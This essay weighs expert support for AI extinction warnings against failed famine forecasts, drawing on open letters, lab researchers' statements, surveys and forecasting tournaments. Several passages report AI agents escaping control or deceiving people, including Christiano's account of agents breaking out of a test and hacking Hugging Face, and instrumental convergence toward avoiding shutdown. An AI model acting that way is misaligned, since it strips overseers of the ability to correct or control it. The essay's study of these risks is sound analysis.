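People who signed agreed that reducing the risk should be a priority, but they didn't commit to a probability or a policy. Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind signed, and according to Fortune (2026) she puts the odds of extinction at "not zero". Someone who put the chance at 0.1 percent could also consistently have signed, since a 0.1 percent chance of losing 8 billion people is an expected loss of 8 million, slightly more than the number of deaths that countries officially reported from Covid-19. The signatures are therefore strong evidence that these people don't dismiss the danger, but weak evidence of how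 large they think it is.

### The 2025 call for a prohibition

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, released its statement on superintelligence on October 22, 2025. The signers called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that people can build it safely and control it, and the public strongly supports building it. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks.

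Extinction does not appear in the text people signed. Hardin mentions it in the surrounding material, at the end of a list of dangers that starts with lost jobs and includes lost freedoms and threats to national security.

The signers therefore asked for much more than those of 2023 but claimed less about the world. Someone who expected superintelligence to do nothing worse than put most people out of work could sign, and some signers' comments suggest that people with concerns short of extinction did. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt objected to AI that would "groom our kids" and make money from advertisements. Russell did mention extinction, but he attributed the estimate of a "significant chance" to the developers and gave none of his own. The statement is best treated as a problem claim with an unusually drastic remedy, although many of its best-known signers also make the risk claim elsewhere.

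The statement attracted almost 65,000 signatures, according to the Future of Life Institute. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed, as did researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Steve Bannon, Prince Harry and seven former members of Congress also signed. Apart from Hinton, the Nobel laureates Hardin names work in physics, economics and nuclear disarmament. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said in the press release that "experts want to ban it". Some very distinguished experts do, but anyone can sign, so the list doesn't show what the typical expert wants.

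### The warnings of September 2026

In July, more than 1,300 AI laboratory employees signed a letter asking for tools to slow the pace of automated AI development, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026). Far more people noticed Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on September 8.

Coxon was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He accused both companies of racing toward AI that improves itself. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he thought the companies' safety work was too weak for the pressure it was under, though he did not call it fake, and he objected to private companies making such a decision alone. He left two months before his shares would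 have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), so he was not trying to raise the value of his own stock.

Coxon's testimony about what his colleagues believed deserves more weight than his own opinion about extinction. He had worked beside them and was in a position to know their views, but pretraining researchers don't necessarily study whether people could lose control of AI.

Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, supported that testimony the next day. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" he wrote in a post that put the chance at more than 10 percent within a decade. He said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. His warning concerned future systems, and Outlook India's *AI Could 'Kill All Humans'?* reports that he considered the risk from existing models "low".

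It is unclear how many people Hubinger meant by "we". The head of another Anthropic research team, writing in a personal capacity, claimed that more senior employees worried more. If true, that might be because senior people know more about the systems, because Anthropic's founders and early employees were already worried when they started there, or both.

Paul Christiano's warning is the most carefully argued of the group. He used to run alignment research at OpenAI, and according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026), he wrote an influential 2016 paper on AI safety with Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive. He gave his reasons for the warning in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), which he published as he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit.

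The first is about how fast AI could improve once it can do all the work of AI research. Each improvement would also make AI better at research, so it could make further improvements faster. Christiano thinks this loop might overcome shortages of computing power and the growing difficulty of new discoveries. If so, six months could bring more progress in algorithms than the previous nine or ten years, and he believes the result would be superintelligence. He thinks full automation could take anywhere from several months to several years.

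The second part is about motives. Developers train AI agents by rewarding them for results, and an agent that has learned to seek reward may get more of it by deceiving people or escaping their control. Christiano thinks recent incidents have shown that this danger is more than theoretical. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI agents broke out of a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

Christiano expects that people who built superintelligence without better alignment would permanently lose control of it, and that "most people could die" as a result. He put the overall risk of losing control at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over the next three, which implies a risk of about 6 percent a year in the second and third years. He described the numbers as subjective beliefs and said he had no model that could make them precise or stable.

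One reader commenting on Christiano's statement recalled that he had for years been the main advocate of the view that alignment was fairly tractable, with Yudkowsky as the main pessimist. Given that history, Christiano's change of tone is more informative to an outsider than another warning from Yudkowsky would be.

Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, estimated at least a 10 percent chance of extinction, which he called "ridiculously high". He was speaking in one of the videos that Palisade Research, an AI safety nonprofit, collected from current and former AI lab researchers. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, which carries a Reuters report, also quotes Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe of OpenAI. He said it was "anybody's guess" whether the outcome would be a cure for cancer, the loss of every job or "maybe all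 dead". Palisade was looking for worried people, so its videos show that some researchers are sincerely worried but not how common that worry is.

These figures look alike, but they refer to different events over different periods.

| Person | Outcome | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Ten years | More than 10% |
| Nanda | AI leads to human extinction | None given | At least 10% |
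| Christiano | Catastrophic and irreversible loss of control | One year | 4% |
| Christiano | Catastrophic and irreversible loss of control | Three years | 15% |
| Hinton | AI causes human extinction | None given | 10–20% |
| Amodei | Things go "really, really badly" | None given | 25% |
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | "Doom", which he may not mean as extinction | None given | 99.99% |

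Christiano's 15 percent can't be compared directly with Hubinger's 10 percent, because people might lose control of AI and survive. If half of such losses ended in extinction, Christiano's figure would imply a 7.5 percent chance of extinction within three years, but he doesn't give the fraction. "Catastrophe" is even less specific. Axios reproduces a chart from a survey by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland, in which experts gave a 12.8 percent chance of catastrophic harm from false information by 2030. The experts almost certainly did not mean that false information would cause human extinction.

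Yampolskiy's is the only doom forecast in the table. The others are risk claims from people who, unlike Ehrlich, think the catastrophe they describe will probably not happen.

Companies have issued warnings too. Reuters reported that Anthropic planned to caution investors about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" before it sold shares to the public. But lawyers put nearly everything that could go wrong into investor disclosures, so this warning adds little to what the company's researchers had already said.

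### The researchers who disagree

Two days after Coxon's resignation, Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science at New York University, responded in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026). He defended Coxon against attacks on his character and agreed that Coxon could testify to what people in the laboratories think. He also accepted that at least some of the companies really hold this belief, and found it terrifying that they carry on regardless.

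Marcus doesn't think technical knowledge qualifies the people who give these warnings to predict how the world would respond. He argues that anyone who forecasts extinction has to explain how a superintelligent machine with a motive to harm people would manage to kill everyone, and he has never seen anybody do this well. He considers Yudkowsky and Soares's book the best attempt, but finds its account of the actual extinction unconvincing. He thinks the people who give these warnings underestimate human beings and know very little about war. He expects superintelligence to arrive eventually, but doesn't believe machines are trying to take over, or will be soon.

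The usual answer to Marcus's objection is that a person can be sure of losing to a chess computer without knowing which moves will beat them. That works for chess because the rules are fixed and one side must be able to win, but nobody knows whether even a superintelligence could quickly kill 8 billion people, some of them in very remote places. Marcus's objection is therefore a good reason to think extinction is less likely than losing control of AI. It is a much weaker objection to Christiano's warning that people could lose control of AI and that most people could die.

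The title of Marcus's essay says that AI will not kill all humans by 2030. Hubinger puts the risk a little above 10 percent over ten years, so he also expects people to survive until 2030. The two men disagree about whether the remaining risk is worth worrying about, and Marcus tells his readers that it isn't. He also argues that a decade of talk about doom has brought the AI companies more investment and power. He may be right, but the warnings could have had those effects and still be true.

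LeCun, who now runs his own company, AMI Labs, wrote on X that any estimate is a wild guess but that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", Axios reports. He gave no figure, but he clearly rejected the 2023 signers' ranking. He had already argued against the motion that AI research poses an existential threat at a public debate in Toronto in June 2023, alongside the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. Bengio and Tegmark argued for the motion.

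In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport recalled hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that the company was months away from runaway self-improvement. Because this false alarm came from an insider, it is a better parallel to current AI warnings than an entomologist's famine forecast. But it is a single secondhand account, and the engineer was certain, whereas Hubinger and Christiano are not.

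Skeptics have also collected signatures. In July 2023 BCS, the British professional body for computing, published an open letter describing AI as a force for good and not an existential threat to humanity. More than 1,300 people from business, public bodies and universities signed it. That is over three times as many as signed the extinction statement on its first day, but the letter's signers included far fewer famous researchers, and neither comparison establishes what the field as a whole thinks.

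### The November 2026 statement on Anthropic

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic sold shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety and a large group of scientists, lawyers and campaigners published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported more than 1,000 signers six days later.

The signers declared that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and accused it of weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for rules that served its own interests. They did not mention extinction. They came closest when they cited Anthropic's own warning that self-improving AI "could concentrate power and escape human control". That warning is Anthropic's view, and a signer could think the company was wrong about the danger and still object that it was building something it considered dangerous.

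Judging by the names, many signers disagreed with one another about extinction. They include Yampolskiy, Soares, Marcus, and Thomas Dietterich, who had declined to answer AI Impacts' survey. The psychologist Steven Pinker also signed, as did Guillaume Verdon, who is known for wanting AI development to go faster. Several of the most decorated signers are mathematicians, including three winners of the Fields Medal. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) rightly calls this a rare coalition, but the signers could form it only by leaving out the question of extinction, which divides them. The statement claims instead that there is a problem with one company's conduct. Adding its thousand names to the number of experts who fear extinction would therefore count some people who reject that fear.

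### Official reports and academies

All these statements carry the names of individuals. The strongest institutional evidence of expert support for the population warnings came from committees and academies, which had to agree on a text. There is much less evidence of this kind for the AI warnings.

The closest equivalent is the International AI Safety Report, written by more than a hundred experts and backed by some thirty governments. According to Axios, the 2026 edition found that today's systems aren't capable of causing humanity to lose control. That is compatible with Hubinger's warning, since he also considers existing models a low risk. The first edition, published in January 2025, described experts as divided about future systems. Some thought loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others saw a modest chance that deserved attention because the harm would be severe.

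The first edition of the International AI Safety Report notes that some experts claim there is a risk, but it does not endorse a probability. It also avoids recommending policies, so readers cannot use recommendations to infer what its contributors privately expected, as they partly can with the population reports of the 1960s. The report is not wholly separate from the open letters, because Bengio chairs it and signed both the 2023 and the 2025 statements.

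The Royal Society and the US National Academies have written about AI, but mostly on narrower questions. The Royal Society's *Science in the Age of AI* (2024) is about how AI is changing research. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) examines whether AI tools could help someone make a biological weapon. Both reports address problems with particular uses of AI, and neither subject required a committee to say whether people might lose control of it. Neither institution appears to have made a statement about extinction from AI, at least up to 2025, and there seems to have been no joint academy statement about it either.

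The academies' silence on AI extinction is weak evidence that they reject the warning, because academies usually move slowly. The New Delhi statement on population came 25 years after *The Population Bomb*, and the AI extinction statement is only three years old. But defenders of the AI warnings can't claim the academies' support. Fifty-eight academies endorsed the claim that population growth posed "a great risk to humanity", and nothing comparable seems to exist for AI, so the population warning had more institutional support.

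## Who counts as an expert, and how independent the experts are

A thousand signatures mean little if the signers don't know the subject or have copied one another. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how an outsider can check. He imagines a novice who hears two experts disagree and can't judge the subject directly. The novice can look at:

- the arguments each expert gives, and how well each answers the other;
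- how many other experts agree with each of them;
- what qualified people think of them, as shown by degrees, posts and prizes;
- their interests and biases;
- their track records.

### Which field studies extinction from AI

Goldman defines an expert as someone who holds many true beliefs about a subject and can work out true answers to new questions about it. He also allows a weaker sense, in which an expert knows the evidence and what prominent researchers think of it. Agricultural economists in 1968 could hope to meet the stronger standard, because they could check their beliefs against each harvest. Nobody can yet show that their beliefs about extinction from AI are true, so people can claim to be experts on that question only in the weaker sense.

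Credentials alone don't make someone an expert on the subject of a warning, because a degree or prize shows only that its holder has mastered the methods of the field that awarded it. Ehrlich's credentials were in butterflies and evolution. Hinton and Bengio won their Turing Awards for work on neural networks, which is far closer to the subject of their warnings but covers only part of it. For AI to cause extinction, people would have to build systems more capable than themselves, lose control of them, and then fail to stop them from killing everyone. Machine-learning researchers know most about whether such systems are coming. Safety researchers, who study how to make AI do what people intend, know most about whether people would lose control of them. Soldiers, epidemiologists and political scientists can help judge whether the systems could kill everyone, but the surveys of AI researchers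 don't include them.

The nearest equivalent of agricultural economics is AI safety research. Someone could become an agricultural economist in the 1950s without any opinion about mass famine, whereas many safety researchers chose their field because they already feared what AI might do. An outsider who relies on their views is therefore partly measuring the fear that brought them into the field, but ignoring them would exclude the people who know the arguments best.

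Safety researchers also don't agree on what they are predicting. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer 2026), by the academic AI researcher and game theorist Vincent Conitzer, describes an October 2026 event where his working group had to list the conditions under which it would make sense to let AI design its own successors. The suggestions ranged from repairing weaknesses in computer security to making sure that the resulting AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer thinks the members disagreed because they were imagining quite different outcomes, and he isn't sure that anyone has thought much about which is likely. By contrast, Abel and the Paddocks were all forecasting how much grain there would be in 1975, although they disagreed about the amount.

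People who work in the leading laboratories know things that other researchers don't, since they use models the public has not seen. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The participants' most frequent worries were about concentrated power and secret progress, so the twenty were not all warning of extinction. The academics were more skeptical than the laboratory researchers that automation would lead to explosive growth. That may be because laboratory staff have better evidence, or because they work alongside colleagues who expect such growth. The interviewers invited 182 people to get these 25 participants, ten of whom they found through personal connections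 and recommendations.

### Whether people who know the safety literature worry more

If the AI warnings are sound, researchers who know the arguments for them should generally be more worried than those who don't. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for this pattern among 111 people with training or experience in machine learning, about two-thirds of them academics. Field asked how well they knew several terms from safety research, including "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same means, such as avoiding being switched off. Sixty-three percent had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name, and 21 percent knew it well or fairly well.

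Respondents who knew the term better were less likely to say that catastrophic risks are overstated (a correlation of −0.23) or that people can always turn off an AI that misbehaves (−0.30). Both relationships are weak, since a correlation of 0.3 means familiarity accounts for about 9 percent of the variation in the answers. Seventy-seven percent of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and this agreement was almost unrelated to familiarity with the term.

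Some of the differences look larger as percentages but rest on few people. Only about 25 people were familiar with "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors. Of those, 15 percent, or about four people, thought people could always just turn AI off, compared with 41 percent of the others.

Field suggests that some skepticism comes from not knowing the research. The cause could also run the other way, since people who are worried about AI have more reason to read about it. In a small experiment within the survey, Field gave each respondent a randomly chosen passage, either one of three warnings about technology or a magazine article that didn't mention extinction. Opinions shifted slightly toward concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. This gives Field's explanation little support, but doesn't refute it, because a few minutes of reading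 is very different from learning the research.

The sample is another problem. About 10 percent of the people Field emailed responded, and those interested in safety may have been more likely to respond. Around ten respondents were safety researchers, most of them from the Cambridge fellowship program that supported the study. They knew the safety terms best and were by far the least likely to call the risks overstated, so they may account for much of the correlations.

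Even a weak correlation in this direction differs from the famine case. The people who knew most about food supply around 1970 were mostly less alarmed than Ehrlich, whereas the people who know most about AI safety are more alarmed than other AI researchers. Defenders of the AI warnings can fairly cite this difference, though it would be much better evidence if researchers had been assigned to AI safety at random.

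### The survey of safety leaders

A survey from February 2026 shows how much self-selection can matter. The 59 respondents were about to attend the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting for leaders in the field of existential risk, and had agreed to let the organizers publish their answers. Their median estimate for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25 percent, and the mean was 34 percent. The middle half of the answers ran from 14 to 50 percent, and nine people gave 70 percent or more.

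The lowest answer anyone at the summit gave was 5 percent, which was the median among the conference authors who answered ESPAI. The summit's question differed in covering every cause of extinction and stopping at 2100, but the main difference is in who answered. People who put the risk at 0.1 percent rarely build a career on reducing it, and without such a career they would not be invited to the summit. The organizers acknowledge that the sample probably leans toward people who had already concluded that the risks deserve dedicated work.

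Polling this group about extinction is a bit like polling the board of Zero Population Growth about overpopulation in 1970. Kingsley Davis's membership didn't make him wrong, but the rest of the board would have been a poor guide to what demographers thought. The 25 percent figure indicates how worried the most committed people are, but it is nearly useless as an estimate of what AI experts in general believe.

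Even these respondents disagreed about what they were estimating, and two of them were not forecasting that AI will kill everyone. One put extinction itself below 10 percent and expected most of the danger to come from disempowerment, which might not make the future bad. The other expected most of the probability to come from events such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilization.

### What happened when experts and forecasters argued

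The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament didn't rely on people who had chosen to study extinction. It set 89 experts on AI, biology, nuclear war and related dangers alongside 80 superforecasters. They wrote down their reasons, argued in teams, and could revise their numbers until the end of October, a month before the release of ChatGPT. The medians were:

| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
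|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction (AI experts only in the first column) | 3% | 0.38% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |

The tournament defined extinction as a fall in population to below 5,000, and a catastrophe as the death of a tenth of humanity within five years. Unlike ESPAI, it left out futures in which people survive but lose control.

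The two groups' estimates of the risk of extinction from AI differed by a factor of eight. Many of the skeptics argued that killing nearly everyone would be extraordinarily hard. About two million people live in the Sahara alone, and an AI seeking power would have little reason to hunt down people who posed no threat to it. AI researchers have no obvious advantage over superforecasters in judging this argument, but they do in judging how capable AI systems will become. Many superforecasters suspected that recent progress was another round of hype.

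According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, few participants changed their minds, although the institute paid for persuasive arguments. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) find this puzzling if the participants were weighing evidence carefully, because each side should have treated the other's opinion as evidence. They think the participants more likely looked for support for their existing beliefs, which is easier when nobody will prove them wrong for decades. Consistent with this, the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. They also overestimated how worried others were.

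The tournament's format may explain some of the stubbornness. One superforecaster complained that it spread the discussion over 59 questions, when a few central disagreements about AI deserved most of the time. The Forecasting Research Institute later held a smaller exercise on AI alone, with 22 people chosen because they disagreed. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20 percent, and the skeptics at 0.12 percent. Because of how the institute chose the participants, the gap doesn't show how much experts in general disagree. The exercise was more useful for finding out which events before 2030 would change the participants' minds.

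Goldman's test of arguments gives no clear result for AI. He thinks an outsider who can't follow the technical details may still notice that one expert answers every objection and the other doesn't. In the food debate, an outsider could have seen that Abel and Rojko counted the Canadian, Australian and Argentine harvests that the Paddocks had left out. In the AI debate, people who had months to find a comparable flaw in the other side's case mostly failed to convince each other that there was one. Goldman also warns that quick, smooth answers may show only that someone is a practiced debater, and Ehrlich, a regular television guest, would have given such answers.

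The expert sample had a selection problem, though that doesn't necessarily make the superforecasters' lower number the better one. According to comments that quote the institute's report, 42 percent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters, and 51 percent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters. Busy experts who thought the subject silly had little reason to stay for months, so those who remained may have been more worried than the rest of their profession.

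### When agreement adds evidence

Goldman shows why many people who share a belief can provide no more evidence for it than one person. Suppose a researcher is three times as likely to call AI a serious extinction risk if it is one as if it isn't, so the researcher's opinion has a likelihood ratio of 3. If a second, equally reliable researcher reaches the same opinion independently, the two ratios multiply to 9. But if the second researcher would have repeated the first's opinion whether or not it was true, the second ratio is 1 and the combined ratio is still 3.

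Most real cases fall in between. Suppose the second researcher agrees with the first 80 percent of the time when the claim is true and 60 percent of the time when it is false. The second opinion has a ratio of 1.33, which raises the combined ratio from 3 to 4. With ten researchers, if each one after the first also had a ratio of 1.33, the combined ratio would be about 40. With ten completely independent researchers, it would be about 59,000. A moderate amount of copying therefore removes almost all of the evidential value of a long list of names.

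The philosopher David Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle isn't true in general and that the formal argument for it rests on an illegitimate assumption. One reason to doubt the principle is that people usually choose whom to follow. If a competent researcher read Hinton and LeCun and decided to trust Hinton, an outsider might learn something from that choice about which of them is more reliable, even if the researcher never examined the danger directly. Followers' opinions would then be some evidence, though much less than the opinions of people who had investigated for themselves.

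Some evidence suggests that the AI warnings share sources. The idea that AI could improve itself explosively goes back to a 1960s essay by the mathematician I. J. Good, and many people have learned of it through the same few authors. The tournament's background material listed seven earlier estimates of the risk from AI, four of which were 5 percent. The list can't have determined the answers by itself, because the superforecasters had it too and ended up with far lower estimates. But because the AI experts had the list, their 3 percent median doesn't independently confirm the 5 percent in the surveys.

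LeCun's dissent makes the agreement between Hinton and Bengio more informative, because it shows that their agreement was not automatic. By contrast, counting hundreds of ESPAI respondents who had hardly thought about the subject adds very little evidence.

The famine forecasters were also less independent than their different professions suggest. An entomologist, an agronomist and a fertilizer chemist all looked at the same few years in the mid-1960s, when food production was falling behind population, and assumed the trend would continue. The agricultural economists shared statistics, and some shared an employer. But each new harvest gave them independent evidence that could have shown they were all wrong. AI researchers get this kind of evidence about what AI can do every time someone releases a model, but much less about whether people could lose control of systems that don't exist yet.

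### Who paid, and what the payers wanted

An expert's interests are often the easiest thing for an outsider to find out. Goldman cites a study of research reports on new cancer drugs, which found unfavorable conclusions in 38 percent of the reports funded by nonprofits and 5 percent of those funded by drug companies. He is more troubled by interests that a whole field shares, because other experts can't correct the bias. A field that needs money may get into the habit of exaggerating its findings to outsiders.

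The Population Council and the American foreign aid agency, which supported the National Academy's reports of 1963 and 1971, both wanted lower birth rates in poor countries. If Merchant is right that demographers muted their criticism of Ehrlich partly to protect their funding, the profession looked more alarmed than it was. Notestein's attack on population control carries more weight because he had led the Population Council and was criticizing a cause it depended on.

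The optimists had interests too. The Department of Agriculture forecast a surplus the same year it wanted American farmers to plant less wheat. An outsider in 1968 who distrusted everyone with a sponsor would have had to ignore both sides and judge by the harvests alone.

Critics of the AI warnings plausibly argue that financial interests lead people to exaggerate the danger. A company about to sell shares gains if investors think its technology is powerful enough to end the world. Safety researchers depend on donors who believe the danger is large, and a nonprofit that decided it was negligible would need a new mission. Goldman worries about this shared interest, which can distort even sincere people's judgment.

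For the companies, the opposite argument is at least as strong. In the cancer studies, company funding was associated with reports that made the product look better. A firm that warns of extinction invites regulation, lawsuits and perhaps a ban, and its employees may lose friends or, like Coxon, valuable shares by speaking up. Conitzer doubts that any company would base its marketing on how much damage its product could do, and he has the impression that many of the employees who give warnings are entirely sincere. The warnings could still help with marketing, because a product that might kill everyone also sounds capable of doing everyone's job.

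Academics may understate the danger for a different reason. Conitzer recalls that AI researchers had become known for overpromising, and that during the lean periods called "AI winters" they learned to stick to rigorous results and avoid predictions. A professor trained in that tradition could be quite worried and still think it unprofessional to say so.

Nobody seems to have measured which of these pressures is stronger. The safest evidence comes from people who gain little from alarm, such as the ordinary conference authors in ESPAI, most of whom don't depend on safety funders and would suffer if the public turned against AI. Their median estimate was a fifth of the safety leaders'. The leaders don't seem to be simply seeking funds either, since they mostly thought their field was shorter of talent than of money. They leaned slightly toward spending less on preventing AI from taking over,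 though they wanted to spend more on preventing people from using it to seize power.

Experts appear to be under less pressure to hide their doubts now than in the 1960s. Demographers who thought Ehrlich was wrong had reasons to keep quiet in public, but LeCun, Marcus and many others often attack the extinction warnings. Large numbers of AI researchers are therefore less likely to be privately rejecting the warnings without anyone noticing.

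### Track records

Goldman thinks track records may be an outsider's best evidence. Only an astronomer can say whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to check. The Department of Agriculture's projection for 1985 could be checked the same way, and it was close. If a forecast of extinction comes true, nobody will be left to check it, so outsiders have to judge the forecasters by their forecasts about other things.

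Experts' general record at forecasting is poor. *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019) describes how the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who later helped to run the 2022 tournament, spent 20 years collecting 82,361 probability estimates about politics and economics from 284 experts with an average of more than 12 years' experience. According to Collins, in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, the experts barely did better than someone who gave each of three possible outcomes a one-third chance, and the more experienced ones did no better than the rest. But they easily beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates, so Tetlock's results are no reason to prefer the opinions of uninformed people.

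In the Knowledge at Wharton interview *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock's main conclusion was that political experts are "pretty seriously overconfident". This counts against Ehrlich's certainty and Yampolskiy's 99.99 percent estimate. It counts equally against certainty that AI is harmless, because overconfident people also underestimate the probability of things they consider nearly impossible. It doesn't imply that a 5 percent estimate is too high.

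Tetlock also found that "foxes" forecast better than "hedgehogs". As Cato Unbound describes them, hedgehogs are experts who explain everything with one big idea, while foxes combine many sources, talk in possibilities and often say "however". Ehrlich in 1968 was plainly a hedgehog, and Johnson, with his "cautiously optimistic" outlook, was a fox. The AI warnings come from both kinds. Yudkowsky argues from a single chain of reasoning to near-certain doom, while Christiano gives modest probabilities and calls them unstable. However, Tetlock's experts were mostly forecasting politics, so his results apply better to how governments will respond to AI than to what AI will be able to do.

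The 2022 tournament is a more direct check, because 38 of its 172 questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. Both groups did far better than educated members of the public, but their individual forecasts did not beat a simple rule that extended current trends.

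On AI, both groups expected too little progress, and the superforecasters were further off:

| Result that occurred | Probability from AI experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics test | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

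The AI experts gave each result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying these four ratios favors the experts by about 65 to 1, but this greatly overstates their advantage because it treats the questions as independent. All four depend heavily on how fast language models improved, so they are closer to one question than to four.

The AI experts' success may also have been partly luck. Experts on climate technology were too optimistic, and by more than the superforecasters. They expected clean hydrogen to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Perhaps experts tend to expect fast progress in their own technology, and AI happened to be the one that progressed fast.

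The superforecasters' mistake about AI progress does weaken their 0.38 percent estimate, since some of them thought extinction was unlikely mainly because they believed powerful AI was far away. In a survey after the tournament, they were asked to assume that AI able to replace human labor cheaply would arrive by 2070. Their median probability of extinction by 2100 rose to 1 percent, more than four times what the same people had given for extinction from AI without that assumption. The AI experts' median under the same assumption was 6 percent. So even if the two groups had agreed that such AI was coming, they would still have disagreed widely about whether it would kill everyone.

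Short-range accuracy doesn't show which group is right about long-range risk. When the Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy scores with their long-range estimates, the correlations were all close to zero, meaning the most accurate forecasters were about as worried as the others. The next large set of questions resolves in 2030. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence*, will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance, and the experts gave it 9 percent.

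## How much the difference in expert support should change belief

Defenders of the AI warnings can use the difference in expert support in two ways. They can answer critics who bring up Ehrlich by pointing out that specialists mostly rejected his forecast, so its failure is little evidence against a warning that specialists support. They can also treat the specialists' support as evidence that the AI warning is right. The first argument needs much less evidence, because it only has to remove a reason for doubt.

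### The argument in premises

A difference between two cases that weakens an inference from one to the other is a disanalogy. Written out in full, the argument from this one runs:

1. A failed warning is evidence against a later one only to the extent that the later one is likely to share its fault.
2. The famine forecast failed because of an error about food production that most specialists of the time avoided.
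3. A warning that many specialists endorse is less likely to contain an error of that kind.
4. Many AI specialists endorse the extinction warning.
5. Therefore the failure of the famine forecast is only weak evidence against the AI warning.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but some premises are less certain than others. Most agricultural economists who published on the question avoided Ehrlich's error, though nobody polled the field, and the agronomist William Paddock made the same error. It is less clear that AI researchers' support makes a warning less likely to be seriously mistaken, because extinction lies partly outside their field.

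Many AI researchers endorse only the claim that there is a risk of extinction. Nobody asked the economists whether there was a risk of famine, so the two groups' attitudes may differ less than they seem to.

The defensive use still works despite this objection, because the failure of a near-certain famine forecast is weak evidence about a 5 percent risk of something else. The defender doesn't have to prove that AI researchers are good forecasters. Even if they know no more about extinction than anyone else, the critic still has only one failed forecast. Suppose, for illustration, that someone knows of ten comparable warnings, two of which came true. Adding the famine forecast lowers the success rate from 20 percent to about 18 percent, or two out of eleven.

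The difference in expert support is no defense against a critic who cites specialists instead of Ehrlich. Morgenthau was a specialist when he predicted a third world war. Most demographers in 1968 thought population growth would keep poor countries poor, a view that the National Academy's reports had softened by 1986.

AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* includes expert opinion as evidence for the risk. It argues that the people best placed to judge the risk are AI researchers, forecasters, experts on AI risk and some social scientists, and that the median members of these groups often put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at roughly 0.4 to 5 percent. AI Impacts also gives the objection that most of these people have no proven skill at forecasting, and that none have shown any skill at forecasting speculative events more than five years ahead.

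A reader commenting on the forum copy of *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* added that AI experts had mostly dismissed the possibility of AGI. That is a reason to distrust them, but it is hardly reassuring, because people who underestimated AI may also have underestimated its dangers. Even if the positive argument works, it only supports a range of probabilities, the highest more than ten times the lowest.

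### A worked example

How much specialist concern should raise belief in a warning depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the concern is if the warning is sound than if it isn't. The AI warning is sound if AI would cause human extinction were its developers to carry on as they are. Suppose someone starts by giving this a 2 percent chance, and that specialists would express concern 80 percent of the time if the warning were sound and 40 percent of the time if it weren't. These figures are illustrative, because nobody has measured them.

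In a hypothetical set of 1,000 warnings like this one, 20 are sound, and specialists are concerned about 16 of them. The other 980 are unsound, and specialists are concerned about 392 of those. So 16 of the 408 warnings that concern specialists are sound. With a likelihood ratio of 2, specialist concern roughly doubles the probability that a warning is sound, from 2 percent to 3.9 percent.

If the specialists took their views from the same few authors, they might express concern about 70 percent of the unsound warnings, or 686 of them. Their concern would then raise belief in a warning to only 2.3 percent. We can use the same method to work out what to believe if specialists dismiss the warning.

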